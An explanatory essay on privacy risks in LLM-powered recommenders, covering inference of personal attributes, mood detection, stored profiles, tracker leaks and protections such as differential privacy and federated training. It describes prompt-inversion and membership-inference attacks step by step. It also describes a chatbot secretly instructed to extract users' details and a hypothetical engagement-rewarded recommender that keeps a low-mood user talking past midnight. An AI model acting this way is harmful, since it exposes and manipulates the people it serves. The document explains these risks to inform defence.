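Suppose a man writes to a film recommender at 9.40 pm, "Something gentle, under two hours. The baby's finally down and I'm on the ward at seven." The recommender suggests *50/50*, a comedy about a young man with cancer. He leaves the description on screen for forty seconds, then writes, "No cancer, please. Not this month." It offers *Paddington*, and he replies, "Perfect, thank you."

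| Layer | In this conversation |
|---|---|
| What the user says | He has a baby, works on a ward, starts at seven and wants no films about cancer this month |
| What his behaviour shows | He writes late, spends forty seconds on one description, and his tone brightens at the end |
| What the system infers | A nurse in Britain, a woman of about thirty, in low mood, recently bereaved |
| What the system stores | "New mother, nurse, grieving. Likes short, gentle films." |

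He is actually a 44-year-old nurse whose mother was just diagnosed with cancer. The system inferred his job and country correctly but got his sex and age wrong. Its inference about the illness was close enough to unsettle him. He chose to reveal only the information in the first row.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) separates memory, the stored fragments of what a user typed, from inference, which goes beyond them, because a system can store a user's words without drawing any conclusion from them, or infer something and then discard it. When a woman asks ChatGPT to help with an email requesting sick leave, the model can guess her role at work and how she gets on with her manager, even though she hasn't described either.

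### How a model gets from ordinary text to personal facts

A language model learns from its training text which expressions go with which places, ages and jobs. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make that manoeuvre. The researchers gave the model the text and asked it to guess, without any special training for the task.

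Most cues reveal less than a mention of a hook turn, but they add up. Suppose one user in ten has a small child, and a user shows five habits that are each twice as common among parents of small children, like writing only after eight in the evening or asking for short films. The odds that this user has a small child start at 1 to 9 and double with each habit, reaching 32 to 9, or 78%. Real habits overlap, so the true figure would be lower, and a language model doesn't do this sum explicitly. But the example shows why a system may still infer that a user has a baby after the one sentence mentioning it is deleted.

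Staab and colleagues' study was the first large demonstration that language models can infer personal attributes from what people write. They spent about 112 hours labelling eight attributes by hand in 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. GPT-4, the best of nine models, matched 85.5% of the labels with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. It was most accurate on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%) and least accurate on income (63%), with location at 86% and age at 78%.

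The researchers labelled the Reddit users' attributes themselves because they couldn't ask the users. They also chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details, and scored only the attributes they could make out with reasonable certainty. The 85.5% therefore measures how closely GPT-4 matches a careful human reader, and the model would presumably do worse on a random person who writes only about films. The bigger change was in expense and speed, since GPT-4 needed about a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that people did.

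When Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes places, names, dates and similar details, GPT-4 still inferred 55% of locations correctly. *Beyond PII* (2025) similarly notes that landmarks can reveal a city even after a tool has removed its name.

A conversational recommender can also ask questions, which a reader of old Reddit posts cannot. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out each user's age, sex and home. The simulated users were told not to reveal these details, but the chatbot still guessed 59% of these details correctly. A recommender trained on engagement is rewarded for longer conversations, so it may collect the same details as a by-product even without a hidden instruction, as Reply B would have done after the break-up.

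Behaviour alone can also reveal private attributes. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which a simple classifier predicted people's gender from their film ratings. Many recommenders represent each user as an embedding, a list of numbers learned from what the person watched or bought. The paper warns that embeddings can encode private attributes, such as political views, even when the training data doesn't include them.

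### What newer studies found

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, could check guesses against people's own answers. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and filtered out messages in which users openly declared things like their age, gender or religion. An open model, Llama-3.3-70B, then guessed from what was left. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a model finds most members of a group and seldom puts other people in it:

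| Attribute | Always guessing the most common answer | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

When the model inferred gender or country correctly, it typically needed only the first 5% of a history. The country score probably overstates how much subtle cues reveal, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the filter also removed place names, and messages in Portuguese point to Brazil even without them. For 212 of the Indian users, the model also guessed religion (0.71), income (0.56) and voting preference (0.52) from the chats. Their Google searches were slightly better predictors of income.

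The model's errors followed stereotypes. It took technical topics as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. It correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it did not place any of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group.

A system often has to guess little about a person's health or mood, because people mention them. About 35% of messages in the unfiltered histories contained personal information. By the paper's categories, roughly 4% of all messages touched on the user's mood or personality and just over 1% on physical health.

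Newer models also infer some attributes better than others. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), 90% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's inferences about the languages a user speaks got high scores, compared with 80% for interests, 67% for current residence, and 45% for family composition.

A more capable model may still make claims about a person that the evidence doesn't support. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave twelve models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Another model, which agreed with a human checker on 95% of a sample, judged whether each claim about the person was supported. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were unsupported, and the rate for GPT-5.5 was 38.5%. Choosing a gift,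 the task closest to recommendation, had the lowest share of unsupported claims, at 27%, and describing the apartment had the highest, at 58%.

An unsupported claim may be true, so these are not error rates. When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer and give their evidence, the same judge faulted under 5% of the answers. The models can apparently separate supported inferences from invented ones when the task calls for it, but they often don't when writing something personal.

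### Reading mood from messages

The simplest sentiment classifiers look up each word in a list that marks words like "lovely" as positive and "awful" as negative, then add up the marks. More recent ones are neural networks trained on sentences that people have labelled, and they return a probability for each category. A developer can also ask a large language model for a label.

One way to compute a sentiment shift is to score each message as its probability of "positive" minus its probability of "negative", then take the change in score from one message to the next. If "Anything less heavy?" gets 0.3 for positive and 0.5 for negative, it scores −0.2. If "Oh nice, that sounds fun!" then gets 0.9 and 0.1, it scores 0.8, and the shift is 1.0.

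*Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Ben Khalifa, Bezançon et al., 2026) tested four language models on dialogue that annotators had labelled with emotions. The best F1 score, weighted by how common each emotion is, was 0.39 on one set of scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, 0.63 on another and 0.77 on a collection of everyday exchanges. A program that called every line neutral would score about 0.76 on the everyday exchanges, because 83% of their lines are neutral. No model scored above 0.16 on fear in that collection, and the models made errors on nearly half of the lines with a negation or an exclamation mark.

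The models' errors may be partly due to the lines themselves, which often have no single right label. Four new annotators relabelled a sample of the lines, and at least four of the five labels (theirs and the original) agreed in only 35% of cases. Most of those lines were neutral.

People's own reports are a better test, since the recommender is meant to detect how the user feels. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 Americans labeled the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Language models of the time reached an F1 of 0.40 against these labels. Human readers did worse, scoring 0.32 if they shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 if they differed on at least two of these.

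In Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues' *AttuneBench* (2026), eleven people held 200 conversations with chatbots and tagged their mood as they went, using a list of twenty words. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 0.11 and 0.14 on matching the exact words, and between 0.23 and 0.28 with partial credit for near misses. The test is harsh because it treats "jittery" and "nervous" as different answers. Detecting a sentiment shift should be much easier, since it only requires telling positive from negative. The result matters more for a profile that describes someone as "ashamed" or "afraid", because such labels are mostly guesswork.

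#### Dialect and irony

Emotion classifiers misread some groups more often than others. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers on 875 Los Angeles tweets, about half of them rich in features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Only African American speakers of the dialect labeled the emotions in that half. Among tweets that expressed no anger, SpanEmo, a popular classifier, wrongly detected it in 25% of those in general American English and 60% of those in AAVE. The rate of false anger also more than doubled for GPT-based classifiers. However, only three people supplied the AAVE labels, and the tweets are more than a decade old.

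This bias could partly cancel out when a system measures the change in sentiment between messages. If a classifier scores everything a user writes as 0.3 too negative, the difference between two of her messages is still correct. But a profile that stores the scores themselves keeps the bias and makes her look irritable. The bias also doesn't cancel out if she uses more dialect as she relaxes, because a friendlier conversation could then get a lower score.

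Sarcasm, like the remark about another superhero film, can also introduce errors into the labels that a classifier learns from. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that distinguished the sarcasm an author intends from the sarcasm readers perceive. When readers supply the labels, they can mark only the sarcasm they notice, so some labels may be wrong.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose a recommender has 10,000 users, 500 of whom are depressed, and a detector that flags 80% of the depressed users (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It would flag 400 users who are depressed and 950 who are not.

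| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not depressed | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,350 flags, 400 are correct, or about 30%. In general, if a share $b$ of users has the condition, the chance that a flag is right is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times b}{\text{sensitivity}\times b+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-b)}$$

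Catching every depressed user would raise the share of correct flags only to 34%, because the false alarms come from the much larger group of users who are not depressed. Raising specificity to 99% would cut false alarms to 95 and make 81% of flags correct. The original detector would also do well on a more common trait such as parenthood. If 4,000 of the users were parents and it detected them with the same sensitivity and specificity, 84% of its flags would be correct.

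A recommender that runs the detector in every conversation and never deletes a flag does far worse. If the errors were independent, after ten conversations it would have flagged about 65% of the users who aren't depressed, and only about 7% of flagged users would be depressed. In practice a detector tends to misread the same people repeatedly, so it would wrongly flag fewer users than this, but the number would still grow with more conversations.

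### What ends up in the profile

Real systems store a lot of information about their users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had obtained them under European data-protection law. The histories contained 2,050 notes that ChatGPT's memory feature had saved for later conversations. Only 4% of these notes followed a message in which the user used words like "remember" or "save", and the system created the rest automatically.

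About 52% of the notes in ChatGPT's memory contained psychological content, such as a user's goals or fears, and 35% of the participants had health information in memory. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't store sensitive facts like these unless the user asks. These numbers are approximate because a language model did the labelling, and it agreed with human annotators only about 74% of the time. The study found that 84% of the notes were based directly on what the user had written, which suggests that ChatGPT mostly recorded what users disclosed and seldom invented things.

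Invented inferences may become a larger problem when a system stores them. Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot in which models updated a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles reached an average of 125 inferred attributes. One of these profiles still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user had described visiting a big city for the first time for fun. No model withdrew an inference in response to a later message that contradicted it. The pilot had only two fictional users, and the models were instructed to keep earlier entries, so it can't show how fast real profiles grow.

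### Being exposed and being misread

The detector flags 400 depressed users and 950 who are not depressed, and it harms the two groups differently. The company now has a record of the first group's depression, which they may have told nobody about. The second group may keep getting soothing films and advertisements for antidepressants without ever learning why. Deleting the flag would help both groups, whereas a more accurate detector would mislabel fewer people but expose more of the depressed users.

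The nurse with the baby suffers a little from both accurate identification and misidentification. Zaman and Garimella also found that the model easily identified users in their sample who fitted its stereotypes and misidentified those who didn't.

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences that a model had drawn from their own chats, and collected 215 ratings. Participants were mostly curious. Their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Fifteen of the uncomfortable inferences were accurate, and one participant objected to an inference from legal records that touched on gender identity. Another 22 uncomfortable inferences were inaccurate, including one where the model mistook a pasted job description for facts about the participant. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising had the lowest average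 comfort, at 1.7.

The participants were young and knew AI well, and the inferences had no consequences for them beyond the study. People might feel differently about an inference that had already changed what they saw or how much they paid.

### Whether the information stays where it belongs

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why the nurse could have a complaint about exposure even though he typed the words himself. The theory holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which a person gave it. A patient expects her doctor to pass her test results to a specialist, but not to her employer. In Monteiro and colleagues' summary, whether a flow is appropriate depends on the type of information, the social context, who receives it and on what terms.

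When the recommender infers that the nurse is feeling low and offers *Paddington*, the guess helps him choose a film, which is what he came for. Suppose the company keeps "grieving" in his profile, and two weeks later its advertising system uses the label to show him a funeral plan. The same information now has a different recipient and purpose. Under contextual integrity, this is a violation even if the guess is correct and no human reads it. It is still a violation when one company runs both systems, because he was talking to the company in order to choose a film.

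OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on the content of conversations, and Meta uses chats with its AI assistant to personalise advertising. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were much more comfortable with the AI platform using an inference about them to improve conversations (an average of 3.75 out of 5) than with advertisers using it to target them (2.58). The questions changed both the recipient and the purpose, so the results don't show which mattered more.

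Nissenbaum judges a new flow of information partly by whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Telling a funeral company which users are sad does not help those users choose a film, even if they expect it to happen. A company could argue that the norms of talking to a recommender are still forming, and that people who use a free service know advertising pays for it. This argument has some merit, because under a theory based only on expectations, mood-based advertising would become acceptable once everyone expected it. Nissenbaum's additional test avoids that result.

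### The objection that recommendation needs inference

The best defence of inferred data is that no recommender could work without it. *IP-Dialog* (2025), a benchmark for personalised dialogue, describes personalisation as inferring the attributes relevant to a request from past conversation and using them in the reply. Even a request for "something gentle" has to be interpreted. A system that did not infer what the nurse could bear that night would have kept suggesting films with hospitals in them. In Monteiro and colleagues' ratings, people were also considerably more comfortable with inferences they found useful.

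By Sun and colleagues' figures, removing unsupported inferences would leave more than half of the models' personal content, and nearly three quarters of it when choosing a gift. About a quarter of the claims restated what the user had said, and about another third were reasonable one-step inferences from the evidence, which the paper counts as acceptable. These figures don't support the paper's further argument that eliminating unsupported inference would mean eliminating personalisation, which is based only on the small share of restated claims.

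So the objection is a good argument against banning inference, but it doesn't justify keeping every inference. Within a session, the nurse can see how the system has interpreted his words, and if it is wrong, he can correct it in half a minute by saying "no cancer, please". A lasting profile keeps the guess without the context of the evening that prompted it. He can't easily see or correct it there, and other systems can use it. Some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted inferences that were useful for one task to expire afterwards, and one complained that the system treated something she mentioned once as "a large core memory".

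If a recommender forgot everything, people would have to repeat themselves. Nobody wants to explain a nut allergy to a recipe assistant every evening, and the nurse may not want to bring up cancer again tomorrow. The recommender could store "no films about cancer until he says otherwise" without the label "grieving", which would only add risk. Where a system does need to keep a guess, Sun and colleagues suggest labelling it as inferred and linking it to its evidence, so that later replies don't treat it as fact.

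A recommender that learns from implicit signals complicates this solution because its developer has a reason to keep the nurse's messages, his forty-second pause and his mood scores for the next round of training, regardless of what the profile contains. Deleting "grieving" from the profile leaves those records in place, and anyone who obtains them can infer again that he is grieving.

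## How user data leaks from these systems and what protects it

An outsider can sometimes learn what is in those records without breaking into the company's servers. They might reconstruct a user's data from the recommender's output, or work out whether the developer trained the recommender on a particular person's data. Even without an attacker, the website that hosts the recommender may pass parts of the conversation to other companies. The evidence for the two attacks comes mostly from laboratory experiments, but researchers have observed these transfers on popular chat services.

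### Reconstructing a prompt from the output

When the nurse asks for a gentle film, the language model may receive more than his message. Software behind the chat window can add instructions, his stored details and the films he has rated. The full prompt might read: "The user is a 44-year-old man. He liked *Paddington* and disliked *50/50*. Will he like *Contact*?"

An inversion attack tries to reconstruct a model's prompt from its output. The visible answer may be only "yes", but the model gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. "Yes" might get 80% and "no" 15%, with the rest spread over thousands of others. Those small probabilities depend on the whole prompt, so they contain information about it.

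Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems*, tried this on two recommenders. TallRec reads a user's history as text and predicts whether the user will like a given item. CoLLM does the same but also takes in lists of numbers that a conventional recommender has learned about users and items. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker turns public ratings of films or books into 1.5 million invented prompts, using dozens of templates.
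2. The attacker runs these prompts through the recommender and records the output probabilities.
3. A small language model learns to work backwards from the probabilities to the prompt.
4. Given the probabilities from a real user's request, that model writes several candidate prompts. The attacker runs each one through the recommender and keeps the one whose output is the closest match.

| Share recovered | TallRec, films | TallRec, books | CoLLM, films | CoLLM, books |
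|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles (age and gender both exactly right) | 87% | 83% | 50% | 28% |
| Titles in the user's history | 65% | 35% | 51% | 26% |

Unlike attribute inference, inversion recovers what the prompt contains, so it can expose details that nobody could guess from the user's tastes.

The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but must be able to send the recommender many invented requests and see the output probabilities. The attacker also needs public ratings of the same kind of item and the probabilities from the victim's own request. Wang and colleagues assume that an attacker can easily intercept the victim's probabilities on their way from the language model to the rest of the system, but they didn't test this in their experiments. Someone who sees only the chat window could not carry out this version of the attack. A company can make the attack much harder by encrypting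 the internal connection and never releasing the probabilities.

The success rates also depend on short, predictable prompts. When the number of titles in the prompt rose from three to eleven, every measure of recovery fell by roughly 20% to 24%. Films were easier to recover than books, partly because 96% of the film titles in the test also appeared in the attacker's invented prompts, compared with 83% of the book titles. An attack model trained on general instructions instead of film or book prompts recovered no profiles and almost no titles. A long chat in the user's own words should be harder to reconstruct than TallRec's prompts.

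A conversational recommender may also be more exposed because it writes whole paragraphs. Other researchers have reconstructed prompts from a model's text alone. Wang and colleagues decided against that method because a bare "yes" contains too little information, but a paragraph on why someone might enjoy *Paddington* after a hard month contains much more.

### Finding out who was in the training data

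In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a record, such as a list of films that someone rated, and tries to tell whether the developer used it to train the model. This can work because models tend to respond differently to data they were trained on, for example with more confidence. The attacker measures the model's response to the record and guesses that the record was used in training if the measurement passes a threshold.

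He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, a survey of this research, distinguish three targets:

- A user. The attacker asks whether any of a person's history is in the training data. The answer may reveal only that the person used the service, but that is sensitive enough if the service recommends recipes for people with eating disorders.
- An interaction. The attacker asks about one particular purchase or viewing. If the purchase was a medicine, the answer may reveal an illness.
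- A relationship. Some services recommend what a user's friends like, and the attacker asks whether the data contains a link between two people.

It is difficult to work out whether a person's data was used to train a recommender, because an attacker may see only a ranked list of suggestions, whereas a classifier often returns a probability. The attacker then has to rely on clues that can mislead, such as how closely the suggestions resemble the person's history. If two people love slow science fiction and the developer trained on data from only one of them, the model may still recommend *Arrival* to both, because it learned from one what the other would like. Popular films also turn up in everyone's list, whether or not the person was in the data. The survey therefore emphasises how well attacks perform when few false alarms are allowed, since an attack that does well on average can still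 be poor evidence about any one person.

A variant of this attack applies to language models even if the developer never trained them on the nurse's history. If the system puts that history in the prompt, an attacker can test whether it includes a particular film.

If a company trains on every user's conversations, an attacker who finds a user in the training data learns only that the person used the service, so attacks that look for individual interactions are more worrying. Training on implicit signals gives attackers many more interactions to look for, because each pause and change of mood becomes a record. It is unclear how well an attacker could detect something as slight as a forty-second pause.

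### Sending conversations to other companies

Most commercial websites contain trackers, small programs from companies such as Google and Meta that measure how people use the site and whether they respond to advertising. Trackers commonly report the title of the page a visitor is on. In a shop, the title might be "Men's Running Shoes". On a chat service, each conversation tends to have its own page, and the service titles it by summarising what the user asked, so the nurse's might be titled "Gentle films, nothing about cancer".

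*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences on 42 chat platforms. The researchers, at Stony Brook University, opened free accounts in May 2026, accepted all cookies and typed in the same few requests, including one for a dentist. They then searched the outgoing traffic for the prompts, the titles and the account's email address. The specialised platforms in the table offer help with education, health or law.

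| Number of platforms that sent other companies | General (25) | Specialised (17) | All (42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation titles | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| The exact prompt | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Conversation content, and also the user's email address | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Both of these to the same company | 8 | 7 | 15 |

The email address can tie a conversation to a named person. The legal assistant AI Lawyer sent Meta and ByteDance the title and the email address in a single request. Some platforms scrambled the address first, but an advertising company that already knows someone's address can scramble it the same way and compare the results.

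Bekos and colleagues also traced what triggered the transfers on nine of the general platforms. When a user opened an earlier conversation, all nine sent its title because the tracker counted this as a new page view. On two of them, Microsoft Clarity, which records visits so that a developer can replay them, copied the prompt from the text box. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) tested 20 chatbots and found three that sent Clarity readable text from both prompts and replies.

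This overlaps with training on engagement, since many of these tools are designed to measure page views, clicks and scrolling. A developer who uses a ready-made tracker to measure how long people read may also be sending the conversation to another company.

#### When users refuse cookies

Bekos and colleagues' figures apply to users who click "accept". In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues also tested what happens when users refuse. They studied ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Copilot, Le Chat and Meta AI, and found that all nine contacted at least one advertising or tracking service. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed material from conversations, such as titles, prompts, screenshots or the conversation's web address.

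After the researchers refused non-essential cookies, 80.8% of the outside services they had found stayed active (Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*). This is weak evidence that conversations leaked, because a service can stay active without receiving any part of one. *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives stronger evidence, reporting that trackers kept collecting data at four of the nine chat services. Paying for an account made no clear difference.

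The effect of refusing varied a lot between services. On Claude, it stopped data from going to Meta and the monitoring company Datadog, and events from being forwarded to eleven advertising platforms. But Claude still sent the conversation's address and the user's email to Intercom, which provides its support chat, according to MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026), a French blog's account of the paper. Perplexity still sent the same two items to Datadog, and Le Chat offered no way to refuse.

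On some services, anyone who has a conversation's web address can read the conversation. Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that the researchers have no evidence that the companies receiving the data read conversations this way. When the researchers planted test links inside Grok conversations, visitors from 14 countries opened them 70 times, so some person or program had evidently found the links, though not necessarily an advertiser.

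Both studies examined general chat services, not dedicated film or shopping recommenders. People do ask general chatbots for recommendations, and shopping assistants run on websites where trackers are normal, so similar leaks there would be unsurprising, but the studies' percentages don't apply to them. Some of the leaks are easy to fix. By the time Bekos and colleagues published their paper, ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers the team found, and TheLawGPT corrected a setting when the team reported the problem.

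### Keeping less data

No single protection covers all three kinds of leak:

| Protection | Reconstructing prompts | Membership inference | Trackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | Leaves less to recover | Leaves less to detect | Helps if page titles also reveal less |
| Deleting data early | Shortens the history in the prompt | Doesn't change a trained model | Can't recall what has gone |
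| Processing on the device | Keeps prompt and output off the network | Helps if no training data leaves | No help if the app contains trackers |
| Federated training | No help by itself | Partial help, since updates can leak | No help |
| Differential privacy in training | No help | Sets a provable limit | No help |
| Removing outside trackers | No help | No help | Stops the leak at its source |

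Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only what a task needs. For example, a system can store "no films about cancer" without adding "grieving", and can title a chat "Film suggestions". Developers who train on implicit signals lose the most, because reading times and mood scores are among the first data to be dropped. Without them, the reward model may predict preferences less well, as happened in Chang and colleagues' experiment with mouse and gaze data. A compromise is to store a cruder signal, such as "read to the end" instead of a second-by-second log.

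Deleting conversations sooner limits how much data a thief can steal or a company can later use for new purposes. Someone who uses a recommender twice a week has about nine conversations on file if the company deletes them after 30 days, and about 300 if it keeps them for three years. But early deletion makes it harder to learn from slow outcomes, such as whether a user was glad of the recommendations six months later. It also doesn't change a model already trained on the conversations. Researchers are working on machine unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence from a trained model. This would also matter when someone withdraws consent.

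Processing the conversation on the device protects users more, because it never reaches the company. But the recommender then has to fit on a phone. TallRec's seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and compressing them to half a byte each still leaves 3.5 gigabytes and may make the model less accurate. The phone also has to get information that changes, such as which films are streaming tonight, from a server, and those requests reveal some of what the user wants.

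Users can install a blocker that stops many trackers in the browser, but it can't stop a company's own servers from forwarding data afterwards. Claude's events reached the eleven advertising platforms this way when users accepted cookies.

### Adding noise to what leaves the phone

Suppose the developer doesn't need to know how any particular user feels, only how many users are in a low mood. Each phone stores a flag that is either "low" or "not low". With a method called randomised response, the phone reports the true flag 75% of the time and the opposite 25% of the time. If 10% of 1,000 users are in a low mood, the developer can expect these reports:

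| | Reported "low" | Reported "not low" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a low mood | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Not in a low mood | 225 | 675 | 900 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Only 75 of the 300 "low" reports are correct. From the developer's perspective, a "low" report raises the chance that a given user is in a low mood from 10% to only 25%, so the user can plausibly deny being in one.

The developer can still recover the total. If a share $p$ of users is in a low mood, the expected share of "low" reports is $0.75p+0.25(1-p)$, or $0.25+0.5p$. If 30% of reports are "low", this gives a $p$ of 10%.

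Differential privacy turns this kind of protection into a guarantee. Under the local version, in which each device adds the noise before sending anything, a random procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(v)=y]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(v')=y]$$

for any two private values $v$ and $v'$ and any report $y$. In words, no report may be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one true value as under another. The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. In the example, a "low" report has a probability of 0.75 if the user is low and 0.25 if not, a ratio of 3, so $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. A report can therefore multiply the odds by at most 3. Here it moves them from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 9, which is the same 25%.

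Because of the noise, the developer would need about nine times as many people to estimate the share of low users as accurately as it could from true flags. The guarantee also weakens with repeated reports, because their budgets add up. If a phone draws a new random answer every evening about an unchanged flag, five "low" reports in a row raise the chance that the user is low from 10% to 96%. A phone can avoid this by drawing one answer and repeating it, but moods change, and each new answer uses more of the budget.

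This flag is also too noisy to use for choosing the nurse's film, since three out of four people reported as low would get *Paddington* without being low. The recommender has to use the true flag on the phone and send only the noisy one.

Developers can also add noise during training on a central server, so that the finished model would be nearly the same without any one person's data. This directly limits membership inference. It doesn't protect the nurse's details when the system puts them in tonight's prompt, because the noise is added only during training.

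### Training without collecting conversations

Federated training lets a company learn from data that stays on users' phones. The server sends each phone a copy of the model. The phone works out how the model should change to fit its user, and sends back only the changes. The server averages the changes from all the phones, updates the model and starts again. The changes can reveal what a user did, so careful developers add noise to them.

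*Federated Conversational Recommender System* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FedCRS, which decides at each turn whether to ask about a feature, such as a genre of music, or to recommend something. The conversation and the description of the user's tastes stay on the user's phone. Before uploading updates, the phone limits their size and adds noise, with a privacy budget of 0.5.

The researchers compared it with eight systems that collect everyone's data centrally. In each test conversation, a simulated user had one music artist or business in mind, and the system succeeded if it recommended that item within 15 turns.

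| | FedCRS | Best centralised system |
|---|---|---|
| Success, music artists (LastFM) | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| Success, local businesses (Yelp) | 97.4% | 98.6% |
| Average turns, music artists | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| Average turns, local businesses | 4.9 | 4.4 |

FedCRS scored 3.5 points lower in one test and 1.2 lower in the other, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of privacy protection because the two systems differ in other ways. FedCRS was better at representing users' tastes and slightly worse at deciding what to ask. The losses seem modest, and on music FedCRS easily beat the other seven centralised systems. When Lin and colleagues varied the privacy budget, larger budgets, which give less privacy, produced better results, with smaller gains above 0.5.

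The privacy protection is also weaker than the budget of 0.5 suggests, because the paper's proof covers only one upload and training takes many rounds. At that budget, one upload can multiply an observer's odds on a guess about the user's data by up to about 1.65. After ten uploads, the guarantee could be as weak as a budget of 5, which allows a factor of about 148.

FedCRS also differs greatly from a modern conversational recommender. Its users are simulated and mostly confirm or reject features, and a tiny network chooses what to ask. When the system is learning users' tastes from the Yelp data, each round of training transfers about 17 megabytes between the server and each phone. Training all the weights of a seven-billion-weight language model this way would transfer about 28 gigabytes. A developer could train a small add-on to the model instead, but the FedCRS results don't show how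 much accuracy that would lose.

### What a secure recommender can still do

All of these protections limit who can learn about a user. They don't limit what the recommender does with the data it has.

Suppose the nurse's recommender runs on his phone, contains no trackers, and sends out only noisy updates for training. FedCRS rewards its model for finding the right item, but a developer could reward minutes of conversation instead without changing the privacy protections. The model could then learn from many phones' updates that people in a low mood stay longer when it asks what has happened to them. Each phone would apply that pattern using its own user's true mood flag.

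Suppose a nurse asks a recommender for a gentle film at 9.40 pm, and it asks about his mother, who is ill. The conversation stays on his phone, so nobody else learns of her illness. But he is still talking to the recommender at midnight, with a shift at seven, and an outside researcher would struggle to discover this pattern because such conversations never leave people's phones.

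## When influence counts as manipulation

Nobody lied to the nurse who was still talking at midnight, and he could have closed the app at any time. Anyone who says that the recommender manipulated him needs a definition of manipulation that covers more than lies and force. Philosophers usually start by separating manipulation from its neighbours:

| Kind of influence | What it involves | Example |
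|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Giving someone reasons that she can weigh for herself | "It's funny and it's under two hours." |
| Nudging | Changing how options appear, without removing any or significantly changing what they cost | Listing short films first after 10 pm |
| Deception | Deliberately causing a false belief | Saying that a film leaves the service tonight when it doesn't |
| Coercion | Leaving only one acceptable option | A pharmacy's assistant won't release a woman's insulin until she takes out a subscription |

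Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. A manipulated person doesn't know what is influencing her, unlike a woman who subscribes because she needs insulin and knows that this is why. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as a cognitive bias or a moment of low mood. Deception is one way to do this, but a true statement can work just as well. A nudge counts as manipulation only if it is hidden and exploits a weakness.

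Susser and colleagues give two examples involving someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one, friends keep putting martinis in front of him until he gives in. In the other, he plans to spend the evening drinking, and his friends secretly agree to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where he will see them, so he stays sober. Susser and colleagues count only the articles as manipulation, even though they did him good. He could see the temptation of the martinis and think about whether to resist it, but he never knew that the articles were part of a plan.

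An influence can be open even if people don't understand how it works psychologically. A smoker who sees a frightening picture on a cigarette packet can guess roughly why it is there. Susser and colleagues imagine a case in which the alcohol industry paid officials to add the pictures so that people would drink instead of smoke. The pictures would then be manipulative, because the smoker's reasonable assumption about their purpose would be false. On this account, the manipulator must also intend the influence to be hidden, and the influence must work.

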